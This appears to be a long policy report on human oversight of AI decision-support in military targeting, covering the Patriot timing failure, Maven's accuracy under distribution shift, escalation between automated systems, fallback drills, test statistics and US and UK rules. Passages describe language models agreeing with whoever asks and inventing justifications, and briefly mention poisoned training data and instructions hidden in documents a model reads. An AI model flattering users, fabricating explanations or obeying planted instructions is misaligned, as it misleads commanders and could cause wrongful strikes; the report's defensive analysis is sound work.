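For the brigade, this could mean working from raw film, paper maps and voice radio for one afternoon a month. The staff should record their scores, because a steady fall would show that they were losing the ability to check the software. They should also repeat the drills after important software updates. Boeing added software to its 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots, and after two crashes and a near miss, investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as the company assumed.

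### Making an objection count

An operator who spots a mistake must still persuade someone to act. As the Gettysburg's missiles flew towards the F/A-18s, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up and insisting.

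Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* says that three officers, including the second-in-command, told the captain, Sanchez, that his arrangements for the strait did not comply with Navy policy. Sanchez went ahead without the extra sailors they wanted because he hoped to give the crew another hour's rest. His concern was sensible because the crew was exhausted, but no rule required him to delay or change course while he weighed it against the officers' warning.

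Armed forces can make objections harder to ignore by agreeing on a phrase, such as "hold, friendly", that anyone on watch may use to stop an engagement. To resume, the captain would have to state aloud the target and the evidence that it is hostile. Commanders should practise this with false objections as well as correct ones, so that crews learn to settle objections in seconds.

Commanders also need to protect people who object in good faith and turn out to be wrong. If the brigade's analyst questions a label because half the vehicle is hidden, the analyst has done good work even if the software was right. Rating analysts by how often they agree with the software would punish the checking the brigade needs. The case for these protections comes from accident investigations, not experiments. The Navy could test a stop phrase in its simulators by giving it to some crews and comparing their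 mistakes and delays with those of crews without it.

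## How automated support fails at critical moments

A crew member must notice that something is wrong before calling "hold, friendly", and this is harder in a crisis. Large attacks are rare, so software has few examples to learn from and its users have seldom seen it handle one. Reports also go missing or contradict each other, while the enemy hides some forces and fakes others.

People also have less time to check AI recommendations. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), has said Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One person reviewing them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing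 with Maven's conclusions in quick succession.

A good record in quiet periods can hide how badly software does in a crisis. If a brigade's software gets 950 of 1,000 labels right in ordinary weeks but only four of 10 on the night of an attack, its overall accuracy is still 94 per cent. The brigade should score difficult nights separately, even though 10 labels are too few for a precise figure.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

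On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting Dhahran's air base did not engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an official review for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and searches only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moves the gate.

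The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to convert it into seconds. One tenth has endless digits in binary, as one third does in decimal, but the computer had room for only 24 binary digits. Dropping the rest caused an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. With 36,000 ticks in an hour, the error grew by 0.0034 seconds an hour.

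| Hours of continuous operation | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the slower speed that GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles an hour, the final shift would be about 575 metres, still far too large for Patriot to track the missile.

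The Patriot computer's timing error could have cancelled out, because the computer subtracts the time of one radar pulse from the time of another. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains that the error remained because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one. On this account, correcting only some of the times did more harm than correcting none.

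Short tests were unlikely to reveal the problem. Engineers had designed Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, moving often and running for only a few hours in one place. A four-hour test would have shifted the gate by about 27 metres, or 10 per cent, and the battery would still have tracked its target. Repeating that test 25 times would not have helped if testers restarted the computer each time, because restarting reset the clock to zero. The Army ran an endurance test only after the failure. GAO later found other weaknesses in defence software testing, such as inaccurate models and no tests of the whole system.

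### Why the correction came too late

American units had recorded little data on how Patriot was performing. The system had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared these might cause an unexpected shutdown. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February their data showed the US Army that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.

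The error grew in proportion to time, so the Army could have calculated that Patriot would fail after about 20 hours. Officials did not do so because they assumed nobody ran a battery that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times", without saying how long that was.

Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) show that the software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. GAO says it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Both dates can be right, since the Army still had to get the software tape to Dhahran.

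Regular restarts would have kept the battery's gate in place without the new software. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so restarting every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day. A message telling crews to do this could have gone out by radio within a day or two of the Israeli warning. It would have given the battery a chance to hit the Scud, though it might not have saved the soldiers because, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all. A useful safeguard for any such system is a running-time counter on the main screen, with an alarm at the longest period that engineers have tested.

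### Maven in snow, jungle and sea spray

Distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training, affected Maven's image recognition several times early on. In Somalia, where the project first used it in the field, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told The Wire China that software that had become good enough for desert conditions fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, because the background was mostly green and the objects were different.

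Manson said that the models failed again early in the war in Ukraine. They could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The team collected new satellite images and had companies retrain the models. The scores began to recover, but this took time. An army attacked without warning might have to fight its first days with the old models.

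The best-known overall figures for Maven's accuracy are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. As Military Times reports them, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are now dated. Manson also said the team struggled to judge the software because they had no baseline for human performance, so the 84 per cent may not apply to analysts in general. Even at 60 per cent, the software could be useful where someone could quickly check its findings.

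Newer evidence is less precise. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's achievements models that "meet or exceed" human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no percentages and does not describe the conditions. Manson's 2026 account reports that accuracy at sea is still disappointing, although the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese vessels and its models can now recognise a Chinese destroyer. On a drone boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Both accounts could be true if NGA means clear satellite pictures.

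Better object recognition would not by itself show that strikes had become safer. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Even if a model identified every vehicle correctly, a school could remain on the target list because an outdated label marked it as a military site.

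Users cannot rely on a model's confidence to warn them when conditions differ from its training data. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was correct about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence, according to Military Times. Better warning signs include the first snowfall, a new type of enemy vehicle or a sudden drop in the number of detections.

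The brigade can also check a random 20 labels each day against other evidence. If the software is normally right 90 per cent of the time, it will get six or more of the 20 wrong on only about 1 per cent of days. If its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, this will happen on 87 per cent of days, and if it falls to 30 per cent, on almost every day. It is therefore reasonable to stop using the labels when six or more of the 20 are wrong. The check works only if someone can establish what the objects were, which may be impossible under thick cloud.

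### Convincing answers from language models

A failing image model may put a box around a bush, and an analyst can see the mistake. A language model's mistakes are harder to spot because it can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models also invent justifications for their recommendations, which often match what the user expects rather than how the model produced the answer. They cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

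Small error rates add up in a long summary. Suppose a model gets one factual statement in 50 wrong and writes intelligence summaries of 40 statements each. If the errors are independent, about 55 per cent of the summaries will contain at least one mistake. An analyst may catch a false statement before anyone uses it in a quiet week, but during an attack a commander may act on it within minutes.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking, according to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). If one officer asks for evidence that the six vehicles carry bridging equipment and another asks for evidence that they are farm lorries, both may get equally persuasive answers. Staff can expose this by rewording the question, as they would in a simulation.

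Some people in the Pentagon have tried adding instructions for a model to check that it is not escalating. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that she had heard one claim that this limits the errors rather well, but said that it needs continual testing. Her caution seems right, since a model that got the situation wrong the first time may get it wrong again when it checks itself.

A more dependable countermeasure is to require that each important statement link to a record that staff can open. They can then ignore any unit number, time or place that has no source. Better wording also helps. Instead of a bare "90% chance of an uprising", Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement of how often unrest followed certain indicators in the past, because an officer can then ask how many cases there were and whether this one is similar.

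### Deception and tampering

An enemy can make any of these mistakes more likely. The oldest method is to deceive sensors with camouflage and decoys. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Models built for exposed vehicles may therefore work less well against an enemy that hides them.

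The position of a force's own sensors can also mislead it. Suppose a brigade's drone watches a northern crossing for 20 hours and a southern one for 30 minutes, and the software reports 40 enemy vehicles in the north and two in the south. The totals make the north look like the main threat, but the drone saw four vehicles an hour in the south and two an hour in the north. An enemy who knows where the drone flies can stage activity there to mislead the brigade. The screen should display how long sensors have watched each area, and the brigade should occasionally send the drone to areas the software rates as low priority.

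Tampering can happen inside the system as well. Someone might corrupt the examples a model learns from, alter a record, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will read. The weak access controls described in the NGC2 security memo would have made it easier to alter records unnoticed. One warning sign is a sudden change in the system's advice after a single new document arrives. Another is a set of reports that fit together unusually well but all came through one channel.

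To limit the damage, the brigade can bar any model that reads outside documents from changing records or sending orders. Staff can also test the software after every update on old cases with known answers. If it fails cases it used to pass, they should investigate before relying on it again. These tests will miss tampering that affects only one rare kind of target, so staff still need to check the evidence behind any attack that could kill civilians.

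### Many tools drawing on one source

A wrong record can look well supported if several tools repeat it. Suppose three programs are each wrong about 10 per cent of buildings. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about the same building in one case in 1,000. But if half of each program's mistakes come from the same faulty map, this will happen in about 50 cases in 1,000.

Combining systems on one platform makes it more important to know where information came from. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. These sources may not provide 179 independent views of a target. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. It had more than 100,000 users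 by September 2026, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. A fault in a shared part of the platform could therefore mislead many headquarters at once, and they would have fewer other systems to check its output against.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor for language models on its classified networks and would never again depend on a single model. A second company's model is useful if the first fails or becomes unavailable, but it will not correct a bad map that both models use.

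Staff should be suspicious when several tools agree on an unusual detail, such as the same misspelt name or the same observation time to the second. For an irreversible decision, at least one check should use evidence from outside the platform. In the brigade's case, a patrol could look at the pump house, or the legal adviser could phone someone in the village.

### Losing the link

A partial loss of communications is more dangerous than a complete one if old positions stay on the screen as though they were current, because the failure is less obvious. American forces depend heavily on satellites, which an enemy could attack, and on radio signals, which it could jam. In Ukraine, many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming, but Manson says this would not work over the sea around Taiwan.

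Losing the link also stops model updates. The companies that retrained Maven's models for Ukraine needed new pictures from the front and a way to send the improved models back. A cut-off headquarters would be stuck with the version it had, much as the battery at Dhahran was while the tape with its software fix was on its way.

How a device restarts can matter as much as whether it works. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) includes Manson's account of an American strike in Afghanistan in 2001. A device used to call in the strike ran out of power. When it came back on, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the weapon hit the American team. A safer device would have restarted with the target field blank and sent nothing until someone re-entered the coordinates.

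Devices can also change mode at the wrong moment. During an American test, an autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, overturned the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. The organisers stopped the test and wrote new safety procedures. Designers need to decide what each device will do after a power cut, a lost signal or an accidental change of mode. A boat in harbour can sensibly hold still, but a drone in flight has to land or return somewhere.

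The time of each unit's last message gives the clearest warning of a failing link. If a patrol normally reports every two minutes and has been silent for ten, its symbol should turn grey, and nobody should fire near its last reported position until a person has located it.

### When both sides automate

Software that works well alone may behave badly when it interacts with an opponent's software. Pentagon officials have long told Manson to expect a war in which both sides use AI that operates faster than people can think. Each side can test its own system but can only guess how the enemy's will respond.

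Suppose two armies face each other across a border. Army A's software detects that Army B has put some batteries on alert, and recommends putting 1.2 times as many of its own on alert. Army B's software responds in the same way, but with a factor of 1.1. Each exchange multiplies the number of batteries on alert by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32. After ten exchanges, 16 times as many are on alert as at the start, although neither side planned an attack and each program followed its rule. Ten exchanges take days if people approve each step after a six-hour meeting, but less than half an hour if software acts within a minute.

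The numbers grow only if the two factors multiplied together exceed 1. If army A lowers its factor to 0.8, each exchange multiplies the alert by 0.88 and the alarm dies down. One side can therefore calm the situation without the other's agreement, but it would also respond more weakly to a real attack.

If activity on both sides keeps rising while nothing new has happened outside the exchange, the two sides may be reacting to each other in an escalating spiral. Software could look for this pattern by marking enemy moves that came shortly after its own side's. A commander can also limit the software to raising readiness by one step until a person finds independent evidence of an attack. A delay alone would slow the spiral but not stop it.

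Language models make such exchanges harder to predict because their behaviour may not follow a fixed factor. Drinkall found that models in simulated wars chose more harmful strikes in later turns, so staff should test their tool over many rounds and against several opponents.

### A fallback mode for the brigade

For any of these failures, the brigade needs a fallback mode that it can start within minutes. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders make the use of decision-support systems reversible and set criteria for continuing to use them, much as commanders already adjust when operators may activate certain weapons. The brigade could put its criteria on one page.

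| Question | Rule for the brigade |
|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Six wrong labels in a sample of 20, no new positions from friendly units for ten minutes, or signs of tampering |
| Who declares it? | The duty operations officer, without asking the commander first |
| What stops? | Software labels and ranked options |
| What information remains? | Raw drone film, voice radio, a printed map of protected sites, and the last confirmed position of each friendly unit with its time |
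| What may the brigade attack? | Forces firing on it, and vehicles in open ground that a person has identified. It needs its division's consent for anything near an occupied building |
| Who ends it? | The commander, after someone has found the cause and a new sample of 20 labels has passed |
| How often do the staff rehearse it? | One afternoon a month, plus a surprise 20-minute switch every two weeks |

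The numbers are starting points, and the brigade should adjust them after rehearsals. The duty officer makes the declaration because a commander has strong reasons to keep the faster system running during an attack. Starting the fallback mode should be easier than ending it. A restart may clear the symptoms for a few hours, as it would have at Dhahran, so the staff need to know the cause before they trust the software again.

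The brigade should switch off only the part that has failed. If snow has made the vehicle labels unreliable, the staff can still use the map and the messages. If someone may have altered the records, the digital map is suspect too, and the staff should use the printed one. A clerk should print a map of the protected sites every day and mark corrections on it by hand as they come in over the radio, because a family may have moved into a pump house since the morning.

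Staff will work more slowly by hand. If they can review 60 proposals an hour with software and six without it, they must drop 54, so they should decide beforehand which kinds of task to prioritise. Protecting their own troops and stopping attacks already under way would probably come first, while supply forecasts could wait a day.

An enemy might also try to force the brigade into fallback mode by jamming its radios or feeding it absurd reports. Stricter triggers would make this harder, but they would also keep a faulty system running for longer. It is better to practise the slower method until the enemy would gain little by forcing the brigade to use it. In the surprise switches, an instructor can plant a fault and time how long the staff take to notice it, declare the fallback and make their first correct decision.

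### When speed is worth the risk

Slowing down can also kill people. At Dhahran, 28 soldiers died because an automated defence failed to act. During an American raid in Somalia, Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had seen. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team has argued that the ten Afghan civilians killed in the 2021 Kabul drone strike would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for drone cameras.

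The Somali case is good evidence that software can find a danger people miss, though it is only one case. The claim about Kabul is much weaker. Better image recognition might have spotted more people near the target, but it could not by itself have shown whether a driver was a terrorist or an aid worker.

Probasco and colleagues mention a rule of thumb associated with General Colin Powell, that a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the relevant information, but one who waits for more than 70 per cent will often act too late. Nobody can measure those percentages during a battle, but the rule is a useful reminder that waiting carries risks.

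By a rough calculation, checking the advice saves lives on average when *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *L*, where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would catch the mistake, *H* is the number of deaths if the brigade acts on wrong advice, and *L* is the expected number of deaths caused by the delay.

Suppose the label on the vehicles by the river has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a ten-minute check would catch eight mistakes in ten, and a mistaken attack would kill 20 civilians. The check then prevents 1.6 deaths on average. If the delay carries a 5 per cent risk of an enemy attack that kills ten soldiers, it causes 0.5 deaths on average, so the brigade should check. The legal duty to verify targets also supports checking.

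When a rocket is flying towards a crowded camp and there are no friendly or civilian aircraft in the sky, speed is worth the risk, because a mistaken launch mostly wastes an interceptor while a delay might kill ten people. If an airliner carrying 200 people might be on the same path and there is a 10 per cent chance of error, a check that catches eight mistakes in ten would prevent 16 deaths on average, more than the ten the delay might cause. But a crew with only seconds to check might catch just three mistakes in ten, which would prevent only six deaths. Firing without the check would then lead to fewer deaths on average, but with a serious risk of killing everyone on the airliner. The commander's best chance of avoiding that choice is to act earlier, by rerouting civilian flights or giving the crew a reliable way to identify them.

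People involved in American planning have told Manson that they would accept more mistakes from algorithms at sea than in a city, because a missed shot at sea hits water. They imagine a declared war zone that merchant ships have had time to leave. This is reasonable if the area is empty, but some boats may not hear the warning or may have nowhere to go. The crew of the Vincennes were also at sea when they shot down an airliner that had not turned away after their repeated warnings.

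Much of the time software saves is in gathering data, before anyone has to judge a target. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, an hour's work included less than two minutes of analysis. If software cut the gathering to ten minutes, analysts could spend 20 minutes checking the target and still finish in half the time. However, GZERO Media (2026) reported in May that language models had raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them was eroding. Commanders who want fewer mistakes should reserve some of the saved time for checking before they raise the number of targets.

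## Testing, approving and monitoring the system

A brigade may make more serious errors with new software than it did with its old tools, even if its operators are trained and it has rehearsed a fallback mode. To find out, testers have to compare the old and new ways of working, including the hours when the software is down.

### Four arrangements on the same cases

Suppose the brigade collects 600 clips of drone film and later establishes what the vehicles in them were. The vehicles carried bridging equipment in 150 clips and were harmless in the other 450. The testers compare four setups: people using the old tools, the software alone, people using the software, and people whose software has just failed.

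Every clip should go through all four arrangements, but an analyst who has seen a clip once may remember it. The testers can divide the clips into three equal sets and use three teams of similar skill. Each team works on one set with the old tools, another with the software and the third during a failure. If each set is matched with a different arrangement for each team, every clip goes through every arrangement and no analyst sees it twice. The order should vary too, so that practice does not favour one arrangement.

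Invented results might look like this.

| Arrangement | Missed bridging equipment (of 150) | False alarms (of 450) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the old tools | 30 (20%) | 27 (6%) |
| Software alone | 12 (8%) | 45 (10%) |
| People with the software | 9 (6%) | 18 (4%) |
| People after the software has failed | 45 (30%) | 36 (8%) |

Comparing people who use the software with the software alone shows what the people contribute. Here they remove more than half of the false alarms and miss slightly less. If they had done no better than the software alone, their approval would have added little except delay.

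When the software fails, people do worse than they did with the old tools, perhaps because they are out of practice or have not noticed the failure. How much this matters depends on *f*, the share of cases that arrive while the software is down. The new system misses 6 + 24 × *f* per cent of the bridging equipment, which is 8.4 per cent if *f* is 0.1. It misses less than the old tools until *f* reaches about 0.58. On a night of heavy jamming, when the software is down for 60 per cent of cases, the new system misses 20.4 per cent and raises false alarms on 6.4 per cent of the harmless clips, both slightly worse than with the old tools. The new system could therefore reduce the brigade's mistakes over a year but still increase them in its most important battle.

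More practice without the software would improve those results. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects whether troops keep essential skills.

### What to count

A missed event is a real threat or important fact that the staff fail to notice. A false alarm is a warning about something harmless. Testers should always report the two together, because software that flags every vehicle will miss no threatening ones but will raise many false alarms.

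Testers also need to count the harmful recommendations that people accept and the correct ones they reject. In the invented test, the software gave 57 wrong labels and 543 right ones. If analysts accepted 21 of the wrong labels and rejected six of the right ones, making up all 27 of their mistakes, the brigade would gain most from helping them catch wrong labels. A rejection should count only if the analyst's final answer contradicts a correct label, because otherwise the test repeats the problem in the West Point results.

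The brigade can use its surprise fallback drills to measure how long people take to detect an error and recover from it. If a planted fault started at 02:00, somebody noticed it at 02:25 and the staff made their first correct decision by hand at 02:40, detection would have taken 25 minutes and recovery 15. At 60 proposals an hour, the staff would have handled 25 proposals before anyone noticed the fault. The testers should report the slowest times as well as the typical ones, since one undetected fault can last all night.

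### Why average accuracy hides disasters

People made 57 mistakes in 600 clips with the old tools (90.5 per cent correct) and 27 with the software (95.5 per cent correct). If one of the 57 mistakes and four of the 27 would have led the brigade to shell an occupied building, people using the software would be more accurate overall but make four times as many of the worst mistakes. The accuracy rate does not show this because it counts a mistake that wastes a patrol the same as one that destroys a school.

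The four-to-one split could be luck, because a split at least this bad for the software would occur about 19 per cent of the time even if the two arrangements were equally dangerous. The brigade should therefore test many more clips that show occupied buildings. It should report those results separately, because such clips will be more common in the test than in ordinary work. It can also set a limit for each kind of mistake, such as 20 wasted patrols a month but no attacks on protected sites.

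### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the software then makes no mistakes in 300 tests with occupied buildings. If the tests are independent, software with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of passing them all. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about one in 20. The result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate could still be just under 1 per cent, which would mean about 10 failures in 1,000 uses.

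Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same limit.

| Independent tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures this would mean in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

It is hard to prove that a new system is safer when serious errors were already rare. If a brigade used to shell an occupied building once in 1,000 decisions, 300 tests without such an error would not rule out a rate ten times higher. Ruling out any rate higher than the old one would take about 3,000 error-free tests.

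One failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. After fixing the fault, the developers need to retest the system on new clips, for the same reason that the brigade tries its finished plan on unfamiliar scenarios.

Near-identical tests also provide less evidence. Suppose the 300 clips come from only ten nights, with 30 from each. If the weather on a given night makes all its clips pass or fail together, the brigade has in effect run only ten tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Usually the clips from one night are only partly alike. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent tests is *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the total number of clips, *m* is the number from each night and *r* is the correlation between results from the same night. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 clips are equivalent to about 77 independent tests,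 and the failure rate could be as high as 3.8 per cent. Even 3,000 clips from the same ten nights would be equivalent to only about 97, so filming on more nights is much more useful than collecting more clips from each night.

The calculation also applies only to the conditions tested, so short tests of the Patriot computer could not have covered its long run at Dhahran.

### Conditions for approval

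Testing can reduce uncertainty but not remove it, so the brigade also needs rules for using the tool. Probasco and colleagues suggest that commanders start by asking how clearly the tool's purpose is defined, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what people and the tool can do together. The table turns these questions into conditions for the brigade's labelling software and compares them with the main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

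| Condition | In the brigade | Directive 3000.09, for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and limits | Labels vehicles on open ground in clear weather, and never decides whether a building is empty | Requires well-defined uses for AI and limits on where and when a weapon attacks |
| Named responsible officer | One officer signs for the tool's use and another for its purchase and data | Gives duties to senior offices and commanders, but does not require a named officer for each tool in a unit |
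| Independent testing | The testers work for neither the supplier nor the office buying the tool | Gives the Pentagon's operational testing office a role, mainly for systems it oversees |
| Retesting after updates | The testers run old cases and new ones before anyone uses the new version | Requires suitable testing of changes |
| Records | The brigade keeps the film, the label, the software version and the name of whoever accepted it | Requires technology and data sources that staff can audit |
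| Near-miss reporting | Analysts report every wrong label that someone caught before an attack | Requires monitoring, but has no near-miss scheme |
| Power to suspend use | The duty officer can stop the brigade using it, and a central office can stop everyone | Requires a way to deactivate functions, but sets no trigger for suspending approval |

A stated purpose matters most for language models, which produce an answer to almost any request. Probasco and colleagues worry that operators may use all-purpose "battle buddy" products for tasks on which nobody has tested them. According to Liang, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Such terms give the military permission to use a model for a task, but no evidence that the model does it well.

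The approval should also specify how people will use the tool, because errors can increase even when the software stays the same. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel's military used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive human oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. The brigade's approval could limit each analyst to 20 labels an hour and lapse if the commander wants 200. Such changes in use are one reason Probasco and colleagues want commanders to keep certifying whole units, not only their software.

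They also recommend an AI safety officer in each unit, who would advise operators and record harm from AI, much as existing safety officers report accidents. The officers who sign for a tool need to understand its test results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study of AI for the Danish armed forces, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) recommend giving commanders enough information about a tool's training, testing and risks. An officer who signs without this information is mainly someone to blame. Making a second officer responsible for the purchase and the data would extend accountability to the people behind the software, who were not held accountable after the USS John S. McCain collision.

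Near misses are useful for judging a new tool because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose the brigade makes one wrongful attack and has 20 near misses in every 1,000 decisions, and the tool halves both rates. Over 2,000 decisions, wrongful attacks would fall from two to one, which could easily be chance, while near misses would fall from 40 to 20, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. But recorded near misses also fall when people stop reporting them. The safety officer can check for this by planting ten errors and counting how many the staff report.

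A fault in one brigade's software may affect every headquarters with the same version, so one central office needs the power to suspend that version everywhere. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says that no company should be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help testers by preventing suppliers from replacing a tested version unannounced. A supplier who finds a dangerous fault would also need approval before disabling the system, so an official who can give it needs to be available at any hour.

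### Directive 3000.09 and software that only advises

On paper, Directive 3000.09 meets many of these conditions. It applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous weapons that attack only what an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Before approving a weapon for service, the officials must confirm that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

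But the directive covers only weapons, so a program that recommends targets to a person would probably fall outside it. If officials treated the program as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the testing rules would apply but the senior review would not. The Pentagon may therefore apply stricter checks to a drone that picks its own target than to software that recommends 1,000 targets an hour.

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. The directive actually requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it allows some weapons to choose targets after someone has switched them on. Outsiders can see little of how the Pentagon applies that standard.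 DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about which weapons the review covers.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that directs other weapons, which would close part of the gap. But the definition would still depend on whether the software can attack without further human intervention, so it could exclude a tool that needs an officer to approve each strike with a click, even if the officer clicks every few seconds. A better test would be whether a wrong output could lead to an attack that someone would not otherwise have ordered.

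It is also unclear how Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to decision-support systems. Trabucco and Larsen list this among the pressing legal questions. The article requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be illegal. Britain and Denmark have joined. The United States has not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules.

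### American rules in 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The January 2023 text may therefore no longer be in force. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing.

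The memorandum covers more than weapons. It ordered a policy on AI in national security systems (a legal category that includes military command and control) and standard testing methods within 120 days. It also says commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable.

A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September. It also covers national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, so it should reach decision-support software that the directive leaves out. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must approve any AI-written change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and important datasets. These records would help an investigator, but the instruction is mostly about how developers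 build software, and staff can still accept a wrong label from a program with flawless code.

Several proposals in Congress would cover AI advice more directly. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) lists decision support in time-sensitive operations among the military's high-consequence uses of AI. A House amendment would extend policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The Senate committee's draft, as Liang describes it, would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Coons and Reed, which would require realistic testing before a system enters service and monitoring afterwards, according to the Office of Senator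 Coons (2026).

These provisions would fill two of the biggest gaps in the directive, but they were not yet law in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain after the elections. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking these systems, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. With too few testers, the military would have to delay useful tools or approve them on weaker evidence.

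### The British rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, so it covers software that only advises as well as weapons. It requires the main defence organisations to have a senior officer responsible for AI, and treats testing and safety as work that continues throughout a system's life.

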